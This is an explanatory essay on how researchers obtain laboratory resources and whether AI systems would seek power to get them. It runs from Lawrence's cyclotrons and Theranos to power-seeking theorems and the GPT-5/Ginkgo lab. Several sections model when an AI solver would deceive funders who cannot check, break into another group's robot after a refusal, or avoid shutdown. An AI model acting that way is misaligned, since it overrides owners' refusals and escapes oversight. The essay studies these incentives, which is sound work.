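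Getting and keeping funding takes a lot of time. In a 2018 survey by the Federal Demonstration Partnership, an association of American universities and research agencies, more than 11,000 federally funded scientists reported spending an average of 44 percent of their research time on applications, reports and other requirements. People who resent paperwork may overestimate how long it takes, but other figures are also high. Danielle Herbert and colleagues estimated that applicants to Australia's main medical research funder in 2012 spent an average of 34 working days on each proposal. Only about one in five succeeded, so applicants spent more than 160 working days for every proposal that was funded.

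An AI system could write a proposal in minutes, which would save most of this effort. But the funder's budget would not grow, so if every applicant used such a system, each would have about the same chance as before.

### Lawrence's cyclotrons

Ernest Lawrence, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, moved through the cycle of credibility about as fast as anyone has. In the 1920s physicists studied atomic nuclei by bombarding them with particles from radioactive elements such as radium, but these particles were too few and often too slow. Several groups tried to build machines that would accelerate particles with a single enormous voltage, but such voltages are hard to contain. Lawrence proposed using a modest voltage many times.

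In his machine, the cyclotron, a magnet bends the path of a charged particle into a circle, and an electric field pushes the particle twice in every turn. As it speeds up it spirals outwards. The number of turns per second is

*f* = *qB* / (2π*m*)

where *q* is the particle's charge, *m* its mass and *B* the strength of the magnetic field. The size of the orbit doesn't appear in the formula, so a field that reverses at a steady rate stays in step with the particle all the way out. When the particle reaches the edge, at radius *R*, its energy is

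*E* = *q*²*B*²*R*² / (2*m*)

With the same magnetic field, a cyclotron twice as wide gives four times the energy, so Lawrence always had a reason to want a wider one.

| Diameter | First results | Energy, in millions of electron volts (MeV) | Money and equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 5 inches | January 1931 | 0.08 | Roughly $25 of materials for the first model |
| 11 inches | Summer 1931 | 1.1 | A National Research Council grant of $500 to $1,000 |
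| 27 inches | 1932 | 3.6, later nearly 5 | $5,000 from the Research Corporation, $2,500 from the Chemical Foundation, a surplus 80-ton magnet, and a building and electricity from the university |
| 37 inches | 1937 | 8 | A rebuild of the 27-inch machine, with money from foundations and the university |
| 60 inches | 1939 | About 20 | A building from William Crocker, a university regent, and money from foundations and government |
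| 184 inches | Funded in 1940, ran in 1946 | 100 planned | About $1.2 million, mostly from the Rockefeller Foundation |

The small machine of January 1931 showed that the method worked, but its particles had too little energy to be useful for studying nuclei. According to Berkeley Lab's *A New Lab for a New Science*, the result earned Lawrence's student Stanley Livingston a doctorate and brought Lawrence the grant for the next machine. The 11-inch machine passed a million electron volts that summer. By then Lawrence wanted a bigger magnet, and he learned that a local company had an unused one, made for a type of radio transmitter that was now obsolete. The company let him have it. His own department had no room strong enough to hold the eighty-ton magnet, and the engineers refused him space, as Yarris recounts in *The Rad Lab*. He turned to the university's president, who found him an empty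 building with a thick concrete floor.

He planned each machine before the last one was working. He had the 27-inch machine rebuilt at 37 inches, which didn't require a new magnet. Engineers began designing the 60-inch machine in October 1936, before the 37-inch one ran, according to the American Institute of Physics' *LBL 60-inch cyclotron records, 1939-1962*. This one was for medical use. Doctors wanted radioactive isotopes to trace chemicals through the body and neutron beams to treat tumours, and a larger machine would produce more of both.

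In November 1939 Lawrence won the Nobel Prize for the cyclotron, and he used the ceremony to promote a machine three times as wide, which might create new particles. The Rockefeller Foundation agreed to pay for it the following spring. Preuss, in *Forging a National Laboratory System in a Time of Peril*, puts the foundation's contribution at $1.4 million, though the laboratory's brochure, *LRL Accelerators, The 184-Inch Synchrocyclotron*, gives $1,225,000 as the total from all donors.

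The American Institute of Physics' *The Rad Lab* puts the total money and equipment that Lawrence solicited between 1931 and 1940 at $550,000, during the worst depression in American history. The depression also helped him, because young physicists without jobs worked in his laboratory without pay and two federal employment programmes paid for electricians and machinists. The staff grew from ten in 1932 to sixty in 1939.

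More equipment didn't always mean more discoveries. In April 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, at Cambridge, became the first to split an atomic nucleus with artificially accelerated particles. They used protons of well under a million electron volts. Lawrence's group at Berkeley had passed that energy eight months earlier, but had spent the time since then improving its machines.

The weight of the magnets also grew much faster than the energy of the particles. The 37-inch cyclotron had 10 tons of magnet for each MeV, and the planned 184-inch one would have 45. The larger machine also had a problem that money couldn't fix, because particles close to the speed of light become harder to accelerate and fall behind the alternating field. Lawrence proposed to use a million volts or more to drive them to the edge before they drifted out of step. Edwin McMillan, one of his physicists, later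 worked out how to keep them in step by gradually lowering the frequency. When the machine ran in 1946, it reached about 190 MeV, nearly twice the planned energy. The magnet would have been far less useful without McMillan's idea, which itself needed a large magnet.

### Using a telescope that belongs to someone else

Lawrence ran his own machines, but most astronomers will never control the main telescope they use. The James Webb Space Telescope cost about $10 billion, and astronomers anywhere in the world can apply to use it. For the year beginning in July 2025, they submitted nearly 2,400 proposals, asking for about nine times as many hours as were available. Reviewers rank the proposals without knowing who wrote them and look at the team's qualifications only afterwards, so a clever newcomer can get time on the telescope with much less credibility than Lawrence needed to get a cyclotron.

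Staff in Baltimore, not the winning astronomers, operate the telescope by sending it instructions. The astronomers receive the data and usually have exclusive access to it for up to a year. After that, anyone can see it, so an unsuccessful applicant may still find what she needs in the archive.

Physicists get time on many of CERN's beams in a similar way. At ISOLDE, which produces radioactive nuclei, a committee examines each proposal and recommends a number of eight-hour shifts. Since 2014 CERN has also run a competition for school pupils, and the winning teams carry out their own experiments on an accelerator beam. They win this time with a good proposal, without having money, equipment or a scientific reputation.

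Applicants sometimes need more time than they get. In 2000, physicists at LEP, the accelerator that then occupied CERN's 27-kilometre tunnel, saw a few collisions that looked like signs of the Higgs particle. CERN was about to close LEP to build the Large Hadron Collider in the same tunnel. It allowed a short extension, but when the physicists asked for another year, CERN's director refused, and LEP closed in November. Many of the physicists were bitterly disappointed, but they went on to other work. The Higgs particle turned out to be too heavy for LEP to produce, so they wouldn't have found it in the extra year.

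Sharing an instrument doesn't end the shortage, since astronomers requested nine hours on the Webb telescope for every hour available. But an astronomer whose proposal fails can't build a rival telescope, so her best option is usually to write a better proposal.

### Why research groups stop growing

Hardly any successful research groups keep growing forever, even though results can bring money and money can bring more results. This is mainly because other people decide how much money a group gets and for how long. A standard research grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, lasts no more than five years. The group then has to compete with other applicants for a new grant, and if it fails, its members look for other jobs.

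Funders also worry about giving too much to the same people. In May 2017 the NIH proposed limiting each scientist to roughly the equivalent of three standard grants, because it had evidence that additional money produced diminishing returns. Leaders of large laboratories objected, and the agency dropped the plan within about a month. Well-funded scientists could thus use their influence to protect their funding, though each new grant still had to pass review.

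The largest projects depend on governments, which can withdraw their funding. American physicists hoped to continue Lawrence's series of machines with the Superconducting Super Collider, an accelerator in Texas with a ring 87 kilometres around. During construction, the expected cost rose from less than $5 billion to more than $10 billion. Congress cancelled the project in 1993, after builders had spent about $2 billion and dug more than 20 kilometres of tunnel. The physicists had lobbied hard to save it, but they could not finish it on their own.

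Human scientists also get tired, retire and die, and an AI system wouldn't have to. But its grants would still run out and Congress could still cancel its projects, because the people who control the resources set those limits.

### Honest cooperation and manipulation

An experimenter who depends on other people has a reason to influence them, and can do so honestly or dishonestly. Checkhov told the Glasgow team that his crystal was worse than he had claimed. The admission could have made them distrust him, but it explained their failure, and the two sides kept working together. Each expected to need the other again and could check the other's work.

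Dependence on other people's knowledge made some scientists generous, but it made the laser builders more guarded. Nearly every laboratory preferred to give information to people who had something to give in return. Collins attributes this largely to competition, because small groups feared that a larger one would take their ideas and get ahead of them. The most open laboratory in Britain was a government laboratory so far ahead that it had nothing to fear from the universities.

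Lawrence's fundraising is harder to classify. In the 1930s charitable foundations gave far more to medicine than to physics, and in 1935 he admitted to the physicist Niels Bohr that he did biological work partly because it brought in money for the whole laboratory. But the American Institute of Physics notes that he did believe in the cyclotron's medical promise. He had his own mother treated with a colleague's X-ray machine. His donors got real medical research, and they could have said no. On the definitions used here, most of this was requesting, though he may have given some donors an incomplete account of his motives. It would have been manipulation if he had told them he expected to cure cancer while believing that the cyclotron was useless for it.

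The American company Theranos is an example of getting resources dishonestly. Its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, promised a machine that would run hundreds of medical tests on a few drops of blood, and raised more than $700 million from investors. The machine could perform only about a dozen tests, and the company secretly ran most of the others on ordinary equipment from other manufacturers. Holmes also admitted in court that she had put the logos of two drug companies on reports that those companies hadn't written. She used their credibility to raise money that she couldn't have raised on her own results. In January 2022 a jury convicted her of defrauding investors.

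The fraud worked for years because investors couldn't easily test the machine. They would have found the problem much sooner by sending the same blood to Theranos and an ordinary laboratory and comparing the results. Honesty is usually the better way to get resources when funders can easily run checks like that and the experimenter will need their support again. When funders can't easily check, a solver that cares only about its experiment may do better by deceiving them, at least until someone does check.

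## When does needing resources give a reason to acquire them?

Suppose that exactly one of two compounds kills a certain kind of tumour cell, and a solver has no idea which. A single test picks out the right compound 90 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the solver can do better by repeating the test and going with the majority:

| Tests | Chance of being right | Added by the last two tests |
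|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | |
| 3 | 97.2% | 7.2 points |
| 5 | 99.1% | 1.9 points |
| 7 | 99.7% | 0.6 points |

The majority of three tests is right if all three are right or if exactly two are, which has probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972. Each further pair of tests adds roughly a third as much as the pair before it, so the gains soon become tiny but never reach zero.

How many tests a solver runs depends on its goal. A threshold solver, which needs to be right 95 percent of the time, stops at three. A paying solver, which gives up 0.5 percent of the prize for every test, stops at five, because the sixth and seventh together would cost it 1 percent of the prize and raise its chance of being right by only 0.6 percentage points. A maximizer, which seeks the highest possible accuracy and pays nothing for tests, never stops. All three need data to answer the same question, but the maximizer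 keeps testing because its goal has no stopping point and someone else pays for the tests.

Sharing the cost has a similar but milder effect. If the company covers nine-tenths of the price, two more tests cost the paying solver only 0.1 percent of the prize, so it runs nine in total. The company then pays most of the cost of four tests that the solver wouldn't have run at full price.

So whether an allotment of three tests falls short, as step 3 of the argument requires, depends on which solver has it. Three tests are enough for the threshold solver, two tests too few for the paying solver, and far too few for the maximizer.

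Once the threshold solver has reached 97.2 percent, it rates a plan with thirty more tests exactly as highly as a plan with none. It has no reason to continue, but it might do so anyway. Even a tiny penalty per test would make stopping the better choice. Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention a worse possibility, that a system content with "good enough" could meet its standard by building a second, powerful system that isn't content with "good enough".

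But with only one test, the threshold solver is right 90 percent of the time, which is short of its threshold and counts as failure. The next two tests are worth the entire prize to it, but only 7.2 percent of the prize to the maximizer.

### A model in which taking pays

In their mathematical model, Benson-Tilsen and Soares divide the universe into regions, one of which might be another group's laboratory. At each step the agent chooses an action in every region. Some actions require resources and some produce them. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on each region's final state, and it follows whichever plan makes that sum largest.

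A "cheap lunch" is a way of getting resources from a region without permanently using anything up. Solar panels are an example, because they eventually produce as much energy as it took to make them. Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens to a region that offers a cheap lunch. If the resources would allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could get without them, every optimal plan includes taking them.

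Caring a little about the region doesn't change this. Let Δ*u* be the most that the state of the region could matter to the agent. Every optimal plan still takes the resources if

gain elsewhere > Δ*u*

Suppose the maximizer has one test and could get two more by using another group's robot, without any lasting loss to itself. The extra tests would gain it 7.2 percent of the prize. If the state of the other group's laboratory matters to it by at most 5 percent of the prize, it uses the robot. If the laboratory matters by 10 percent, the theorem no longer applies and the maximizer may leave the robot alone. The threshold solver gains the whole prize from the extra tests, so it would use the robot even if the laboratory mattered by half the prize.

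Their toy example is a universe made of 0s and 1s, in which the agent wants as many 1s as possible. It can burn a digit to get the energy to change another. It burns nearly every digit in a region it doesn't care about, and if it does care about the region, it turns nearly every digit into a 1 or burns it. In both cases, a human who lived in the region and liked its original pattern would lose that pattern.

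The theorems are valid, but what they show about laboratories is limited because, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit, the agent in their model is more or less omniscient. Such an agent would already know which compound works, so it might want another laboratory's electricity or metal but would have no use for that laboratory's experiments.

In the model, any action that enlarges the agent's pool of resources also counts as acquiring them. If the solver could get the robot by emailing a request, that would satisfy the theorem as well as a break-in would. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that the agent trades and cooperates only as long as this brings in more than force does. Whether it does depends partly on the resources each approach would use up, which vary with the laboratory.

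### Power as the ability to reach many goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the assumption that the agent's goal depends on resources. They asked what agents would do if we knew nothing about their goals. Their agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. It values a reward *t* steps away at γ^*t* times its full amount, where γ is between 0 and 1. They define the power of a state *s* as

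POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ *V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*) ]

*V*\* is the total reward the agent can collect from *s* if it acts as well as possible, *R*(*s*) is the reward for already being in *s*, and E averages over many possible reward functions. So power is how well an agent could do on average across many different goals.

Turner illustrates this in a blog post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. An agent can eat candy, or it can wait and then choose between a chocolate bar and hugging a friend. Whichever of the three it ends up with lasts for ever. If the rewards are random and the agent cares mostly about the distant future, it should wait unless candy is its favourite, so two-thirds of possible agents wait. If it cares only about the next step, candy and waiting are equally likely to be better.

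In the general theorem, one action opens up all the options that another does, or options with the same structure, plus something more. Turner and colleagues prove that the first action is at least as good for "most" reward functions. By this they mean that, across all the ways of shuffling any reward function's rewards among the states, the first action is better at least as often as the second. Shutdown usually appears in such models as a single state with no way out, so few shuffles make it the better choice.

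A laboratory plausibly opens up many options, but the theorem doesn't mean that agents keep acquiring laboratories indefinitely. Turner compares these agents to consumers, who gain money to spend it. He also gives a case in which about 91 percent of agents choose the option with less power, because of how the rewards are distributed. What counts as a useful step also depends on what the agent already has. Most people who want to reach a random point on Earth should start by driving to the nearest airport, but someone with a private jet that can land anywhere doesn't need to.

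Turner's agent, like the omniscient one, has nothing to discover, because it sees the whole state of its world and already follows the best possible policy. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, weakened these assumptions. They consider any decision procedure that someone could direct toward different outcomes by changing a setting, such as the goal. If more outcomes can be reached by gaining power than by giving it up, most settings lead the procedure to gain it. This result applies to every procedure whose choices depend only on the expected utility of the outcomes, and to some that are far from optimal.

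In May 2023 Turner added a note to his blog post saying the post was correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He now thinks it gives a very unrealistic picture of what rewards do in training. A developer uses rewards to shape a system's behaviour, and the resulting system need not try to get as much reward as possible.

### Worth having and worth pursuing

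In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow distinguishes what would be valuable to have from what is rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help him achieve his goals, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money. If someone asks a superintelligent robot to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would only delay it. Likewise, if the company in the tumour example wants its compound within a year, a laboratory that takes eighteen months to build won't help, however good it is.

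Some people answer that acquiring resources would have few drawbacks for a superintelligent system. Gallow replies that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this answer assumes something about the agent's desires. He is right in general, but delay and failure are drawbacks for almost any agent with a deadline. A system that could get a laboratory faster and more safely than people can would have more reason to try.

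Gallow also asks what an agent would choose if its desires were random. He assumes that no possible world is more likely to please it than any other, that pleasant and unpleasant surprises are equally likely, and that its liking for one world reveals nothing about its liking for another. Under these assumptions, in a one-off decision, the agent is as likely to prefer any act to any other as the reverse. But he finds three biases, none of them a general bias towards resources:

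- It tends to choose acts that leave less to chance.
- In many decisions, it tends to keep its current desires.
- It tends to choose acts that allow more choices later.

He measures how little an act leaves to chance by taking the probability of each possible world, squaring it, adding up the squares and taking the square root. An act with only one possible result scores 1, and an act with ten equally likely results scores about 0.32. Setting up a new laboratory can have many results, so this bias might count against it.

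The bias towards more choices is also less alarming than it sounds. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Most plans begin with roulette, so an agent with random desires would probably play roulette first.

Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea that power is a convergent goal. In his framework, an agent gains power when it can bring about every probability distribution over outcomes that it could before, plus some new ones. He proves that an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the option with more power. If the new distributions surround the old ones, the agent is almost certain to choose that option. He suggests that money, energy and computing power may come close to meeting this condition, because they help with nearly anything.

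Tarsney's agents, unlike those in the earlier models, can have something to learn. If a test is free, the solver can ignore the result and do what it would have done anyway, so the test can only add to what it is able to bring about. Real tests require giving something up, and the solver that has to do so turns down the sixth and seventh tests even though it would learn from them.

Gallow thinks results like these are easy to prove because abilities that take nothing to acquire are never a disadvantage, and that the same reasoning would show that everyone wants birthday candles that take nothing to acquire. Tarsney answers that an agent that strictly prefers more power will also give up something or take some risk to get it. This reply is useful, but it doesn't show how much the agent will give up.

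He also proves that no complete ranking of options by power could predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets an agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that wants to avoid one outcome and is happy with the rest should take the first position. An agent that wants only one outcome should take the second, which gives that outcome a 25 percent chance instead of 11 percent. A drug developer faces a similar choice between a toxicology laboratory and a machine for screening compounds. Neither is more powerful in every case, so we have to know what the developer lacks to predict which it will choose.

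### From some power to a great deal

Thorstad argues that an agent that pursues power needn't pursue a catastrophic amount of it, and hardly anyone wants to rule the world. He hopes to receive his salary every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He calls the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and finds that the usual arguments don't establish it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which can seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because they care at least a little about the people in the competing countries.

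Thorstad objects that Turner and colleagues prove that agents tend to avoid shutdown, but only conjecture that agents tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. The results also depend on how one sets up the model. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. By the same count of shuffles, most reward functions then favour going to Dreamland. A defender could reply that a sensible agent would see all those states as much the same, but would then have to accept that the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

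His deepest objection is that shuffled goals may reveal little about real ones. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we swap the numbers, he becomes a robber. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, most shuffles favour a crime. Yet the added options make him no more likely to commit one, because his values came from his upbringing rather than a shuffle, and developers don't pick an AI system's values by shuffling either.

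Turner and Tadepalli's extension doesn't answer this, because it counts the possible settings without showing which ones developers are likely to choose. Tarsney's more modest answer is that he uses random goals to represent our ignorance, without claiming that real systems will have them. The default tendency to seek power won't matter much if developers can reliably give systems good values, but if they can't, even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about.

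Thorstad is optimistic about AI systems' values. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that language models understand what people mean by such a goal, but much weaker evidence about what a system would do when working alone, short of laboratory time and close to a deadline.

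The argument from experiments doesn't rely on random goals, because the company chose the goal and everyone knows what it is. The objections to shuffling therefore don't apply, but the theorems also give the argument little support. Its conclusion is much weaker than Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, since a solver that takes thirty-nine robots has done something seriously wrong but is nowhere near world domination.

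In *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, Fourie (2025) applies to AI systems Aristotle's idea that some things are necessary only given an end. For instance, if there is to be a saw, it needs iron teeth. In Fourie's account, an AI system's ends come from the people who design, train and use it, and certain conditions are necessary for reaching a given end in a particular environment. Fourie concludes that we should manage instrumental goals as a normal feature of advanced AI systems instead of hoping to eliminate them.

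This describes the threshold solver well, because it can't succeed with one test. But the fact that a goal requires resources doesn't determine who should get them or how. A saw needs iron, for example, but the smith provides it.

### How much risk is the need worth?

Tarsney considers an agent that can keep what it has or run a risk for the sake of more power. Let *u*₀ be the value of keeping its allotment, *u*₁ the value of having the extra resources, and *p* the chance that someone catches the solver, stops it and leaves it with nothing. The solver gains by trying if

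(1 − *p*) × *u*₁ > *u*₀, or *p* < 1 − *u*₀/*u*₁

The majority tests supply the numbers, if the extra tests are otherwise free:

| Solver | Tests it has | Tests it could have | Largest risk it would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 1 | 3 | 7.4% |
| Maximizer | 3 | 5 | 2.0% |
| Maximizer | 5 | 7 | 0.6% |
| Threshold solver | 1 | 3 | Anything short of certain failure |
| Threshold solver | 3 | 5 | None |

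The maximizer can always use more resources, but a small chance of getting caught is soon enough to deter it. It will keep taking resources if it can't get caught or if getting caught would do it little harm. The threshold solver is harmless once it has the three tests it needs. With only one test, it has nothing to lose, so it would accept a 99 percent chance of disaster for a 1 percent chance of success.

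So a solver with a modest goal can be more reckless than one with an unlimited goal if its allotment of tests is too small. The company can prevent this by supplying two more tests. It can also give the solver credit for admitting that it fell short. If an honest report of "90 percent sure" earned 80 percent of the prize, the threshold solver would accept a risk of at most 20 percent. Designers who give a system an all-or-nothing goal should be confident that it can reach the goal with the resources it already has.

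### Five routes to a laboratory

Even a solver with a strong reason to get more laboratory time can choose how to get it.

| Route | Cost | Delay | Risk of opposition | Human skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | A proposal | Days to months, perhaps ending in a refusal | Low | Often comes with the equipment |
| Hiring | The market price | Short if a laboratory has room | Low if the money is the solver's to spend | Comes with the service |
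| Trading | Something the owner wants | The time it takes to find a partner and agree terms | Moderate, because rivals may hold back | The partner can share it |
| Misleading persuasion | Little at first, but a great deal if someone checks | About the same as asking | High after discovery | Lasts until discovery |
| Taking | Little for data or computer time, a lot for a guarded building | Minutes for a login, much longer for a building | High | None |

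Taking a resource works best when it can be used without its owner's help. Data and computer time are as useful when stolen as when borrowed, but the Moscow sapphire was useless to people who didn't know how much grease to put on the thread. An autonomous laboratory is much more like the computer, because software chooses the experiments and machines do most of the handling, so taking it would be more useful than taking the sapphire.

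Solvers can use some resources without taking them from anyone else. Tarsney points out that one agent's power needn't reduce another's. He gives the example of a group of friends so meek that each would accept any pizza the others suggested, so each has complete power over the toppings. Similarly, any number of solvers can download the same public data on protein structures. But when one group uses an hour of robot time, that hour is unavailable to other groups.

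These differences affect step 4, which requires that acquiring resources serve the goal better than every alternative. The philosopher Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that arguments of this kind need an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. One natural account is that an act promotes a goal if it raises the chance of success, but this account also has to specify what the act is compared with. Breaking into another group's robot may well raise the chance of success compared with doing nothing, but not compared with asking for the robot if the owner would have said yes.

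A solver could also ask first and break in only after a refusal. The drawback is that the request warns the owner. Let *a* be the chance that the owner agrees, *p* the chance that an unannounced break-in fails, and *q* the chance that a break-in fails after a refusal. For the threshold solver, asking first is better if

(1 − *a*) × *q* < *p*

Suppose the owner of a resource grants 70 percent of requests, and a break-in fails 20 percent of the time if the owner has no warning and 50 percent of the time if a request has alerted them. A solver that asks first, and breaks in only if refused, fails 15 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for breaking in without asking. Asking first is therefore the better plan, even though a refusal leaves the solver with a riskier break-in. Owners who want solvers to ask can make permission easy to get and break-ins difficult.

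But if the owner refuses, the threshold solver still breaks in, because a 50 percent chance of success is better than none. The maximizer accepts a risk of at most 7.4 percent, so it doesn't break in. Both would send the same polite request, so the owner couldn't tell from it which one would accept a refusal.

Everything so far assumes that the solver minds breaking in only if it gets caught. If it also gives some weight to the owner's refusal itself, or to an instruction to stay within its allotment, step 5 can fail even when taking the resources would work. Tarsney notes that an agent might have such an aversion to seeking power, but he thinks an attraction to power is just as likely if we know nothing about the agent's values. Developers who have trained a system to respect refusals do know something about its values, though they may be wrong about how well the training worked.

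### Does needing people lead to cooperation?

A solver usually gets more from willing experimenters than from stolen equipment, so it may have a selfish reason to treat people well. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite two writers who argued for this idea more generally. Mark Waser thought that cooperation and trade are themselves convergent instrumental goals, which would push intelligent systems towards ethical behaviour. J. Storrs Hall expected powerful AI systems to behave ethically to benefit from trade, since even a system that is better than people at everything can gain by leaving some tasks to them.

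A simple model of repeated dealings shows when this works. Suppose a laboratory's help is worth *b* to the solver each time, and the solver could cheat once for an extra gain of *g*. If it cheats, the laboratory finds out and never helps again. After each experiment, there is a probability δ that the solver will need the laboratory for another. Cooperation pays as long as

*g* ≤ δ*b* / (1 − δ)

If δ is 0.9, the solver should resist any temptation worth less than nine experiments, but if δ is 0.5, it should resist only those worth less than one experiment. If it will never need the laboratory again, δ is zero and it no longer has this reason to be honest.

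The standard argument is that a solver will cooperate with people only while it needs them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that a system will trade with humans when trade is the easiest way to get resources from them. They consider this a reasonable assumption as long as the system isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole. A system that could fill the world with robotic laboratories without being stopped would do so, unless its goals gave it a reason not to. Tarsney similarly expects agents to be strongly drawn to power when they have a good chance of making it near-absolute. He thinks the attraction is much harder to predict in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people have rivals and seeking power is risky.

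Dependence can also lead to unfriendly behaviour. A solver that needs technicians could deceive them, as Theranos deceived its investors. It also has a reason to train robots to replace them, because technicians can refuse requests and only work certain hours. It might even try to force people to help, though force is a poor way to get skilled laboratory work. A threatened technician could answer every question truthfully but volunteer nothing, as some of the laser builders' hosts did.

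Skill also makes it hard for a solver to know when it has stopped needing people. Even when its robots can repeat every experiment that humans have taught them, a new experiment often calls for a new trick, and the people who could have found it may no longer be willing to help. A solver that is unsure whether it will need them should keep δ well above zero in its calculations. It would become less cautious as its robots got better at learning new techniques by themselves.

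If a solver's goal has a definite end, it stops needing people and laboratories at the same time, when the work is finished. The threshold solver has no reason to cheat its technicians after the third test, because it no longer needs anything they have. Its incentive to take the laboratory is strongest before then, if machines can already do the technicians' work but the solver still needs the laboratory.

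## Can an AI have experiments done without controlling the resources?

In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks published an experiment in which a laboratory spent six months testing designs sent by GPT-5, a language model. GPT-5 also wrote notes about the results. People did all the buying and controlled the equipment.

### GPT-5 in Ginkgo's laboratory

The task was to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, a way to make proteins without growing living cells. Technicians break open bacteria and keep an extract that contains the cells' protein-making machinery. They add DNA that encodes the protein they want, along with salts, sugars and other reagents. The ingredients affect each other, so it's hard to predict which mixture will work best. The aim was to reduce

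cost per gram = cost of a litre of mixture / grams of protein it yields

The best published recipe, from researchers at Northwestern University, cost $1,676 a litre and yielded 2.4 grams, or $698 a gram.

Smith, Wong and colleagues describe six rounds of experiments in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. In each round, GPT-5 designed experiments for plastic plates with 384 tiny wells. Each plate held four copies of 78 mixtures, plus controls. A program rejected any design that used ingredients the laboratory didn't have or volumes outside the permitted range. Robots mixed the ingredients, kept the plates warm, usually for 20 hours, and measured how brightly the test protein glowed. GPT-5 then received the results and designed the next round.

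| Round | Plates | Mixtures | What people changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | Staff adjusted the stock solutions so that the robots dispensed them more accurately. |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | Staff asked GPT-5 to rank the extra reagents it wanted, and began buying them. |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | GPT-5 could use some of the new reagents. Afterwards, staff improved the DNA template and the cell extract. |
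| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | GPT-5 got internet access, a computer, data tools, the Northwestern paper and more detailed results. |
| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | Little changed. |
| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | Staff chose between designs with a scoring guide written by experts. |

Published counts of the mixtures disagree. This report uses the total from the paper's results section, 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates, although the figures for the separate rounds add up to 28,008. The paper's discussion section and OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) give a total of about 36,000 on 580 plates.

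The cheapest mixture cost $422 a gram, 40 percent less than the Northwestern recipe, and yielded 3.04 grams a litre. Staff measured that yield by hand in small tubes. In the robots' wells, where the mixture gets less oxygen, the same recipe yielded 0.29 grams a litre. People seem to have contributed part of the saving. Cell extract and DNA made up more than 90 percent of the cost of the Northwestern recipe, and Ginkgo's standard reaction used less of both before GPT-5 varied anything else.

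The results may not carry over to other proteins. When staff tried one of the best mixtures on twelve others, only six showed up on a standard gel.

### What GPT-5 lacked

In the second round, GPT-5 often used its notebook entries to suggest reagents that weren't on its list. It proposed more than 20 in all, so many that staff asked it to rank them and then bought the ones that were commercially available. It also suggested several enzymes that might regenerate an expensive ingredient, but most of them couldn't be bought, so it did without them.

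GPT-5 could therefore have used more than it was allotted, and it got more by asking. It used the new reagents sparingly at first and more often from the fourth round, and several ended up in the best mixtures. It had suggested some of the Northwestern recipe's important ingredients before it saw the recipe, which is some evidence that it understood the chemistry. But staff could have copied those ingredients from the Northwestern paper, so GPT-5 may have gained less by asking than it seems.

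The largest improvement came in the fourth round, just after people had given GPT-5 internet access, the data tools and the paper, and had improved the DNA template and the extract. As The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* points out, these changes came at the same time, so it's hard to tell how much each one helped. Most of them gave GPT-5 information, which people could share without losing anything, and none gave it control of a machine.

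The work still took a lot of skilled labour. According to the paper, eight people made cell extract, and eight loaded the machines and did the manual experiments. Others made the DNA, mixed the stock solutions, wrote the robots' instructions and watched the equipment remotely.

The experiment shows that requests can be enough, but it doesn't show how GPT-5 would have responded to a refusal if it had another way to get the work done. GPT-5 had little opportunity to misbehave, and the staff also wanted the project to succeed.

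### Laboratories hired by the job

Customers of Ginkgo's "cloud laboratory" send it experiments over the internet and get data back. Like an astronomer with time on the Webb telescope, the customer never operates the instrument. Several companies now sell this kind of service. In December 2026 Amazon committed up to $100 million to a programme in which its researchers use Lila Sciences' robots, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Launches Discovery Labs With $100 Million Push to Find New Materials* (2026). AI suggests an experiment, Lila's robots run it, and the result determines what to try next. Amazon will own all the discoveries, as 中财网's *亚马逊1亿重注AI材料实验室 剑指低碳量子突破* (2026) reports, while Lila will still own the robots.

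Whether to hire or own depends largely on how many experiments someone needs. If a laboratory costs *F* to build, a hired test costs *h* and a test in one's own laboratory costs *v*, owning is cheaper when

number of tests > *F* / (*h* − *v*)

If a laboratory costs $1 million and each test costs $50 to hire out or $10 to run in-house, buying the laboratory breaks even at 25,000 tests. The system in the tumour example needed at most 25,000, so at these prices it would gain nothing by owning a laboratory. A solver whose goal never ends would eventually pass the break-even point.

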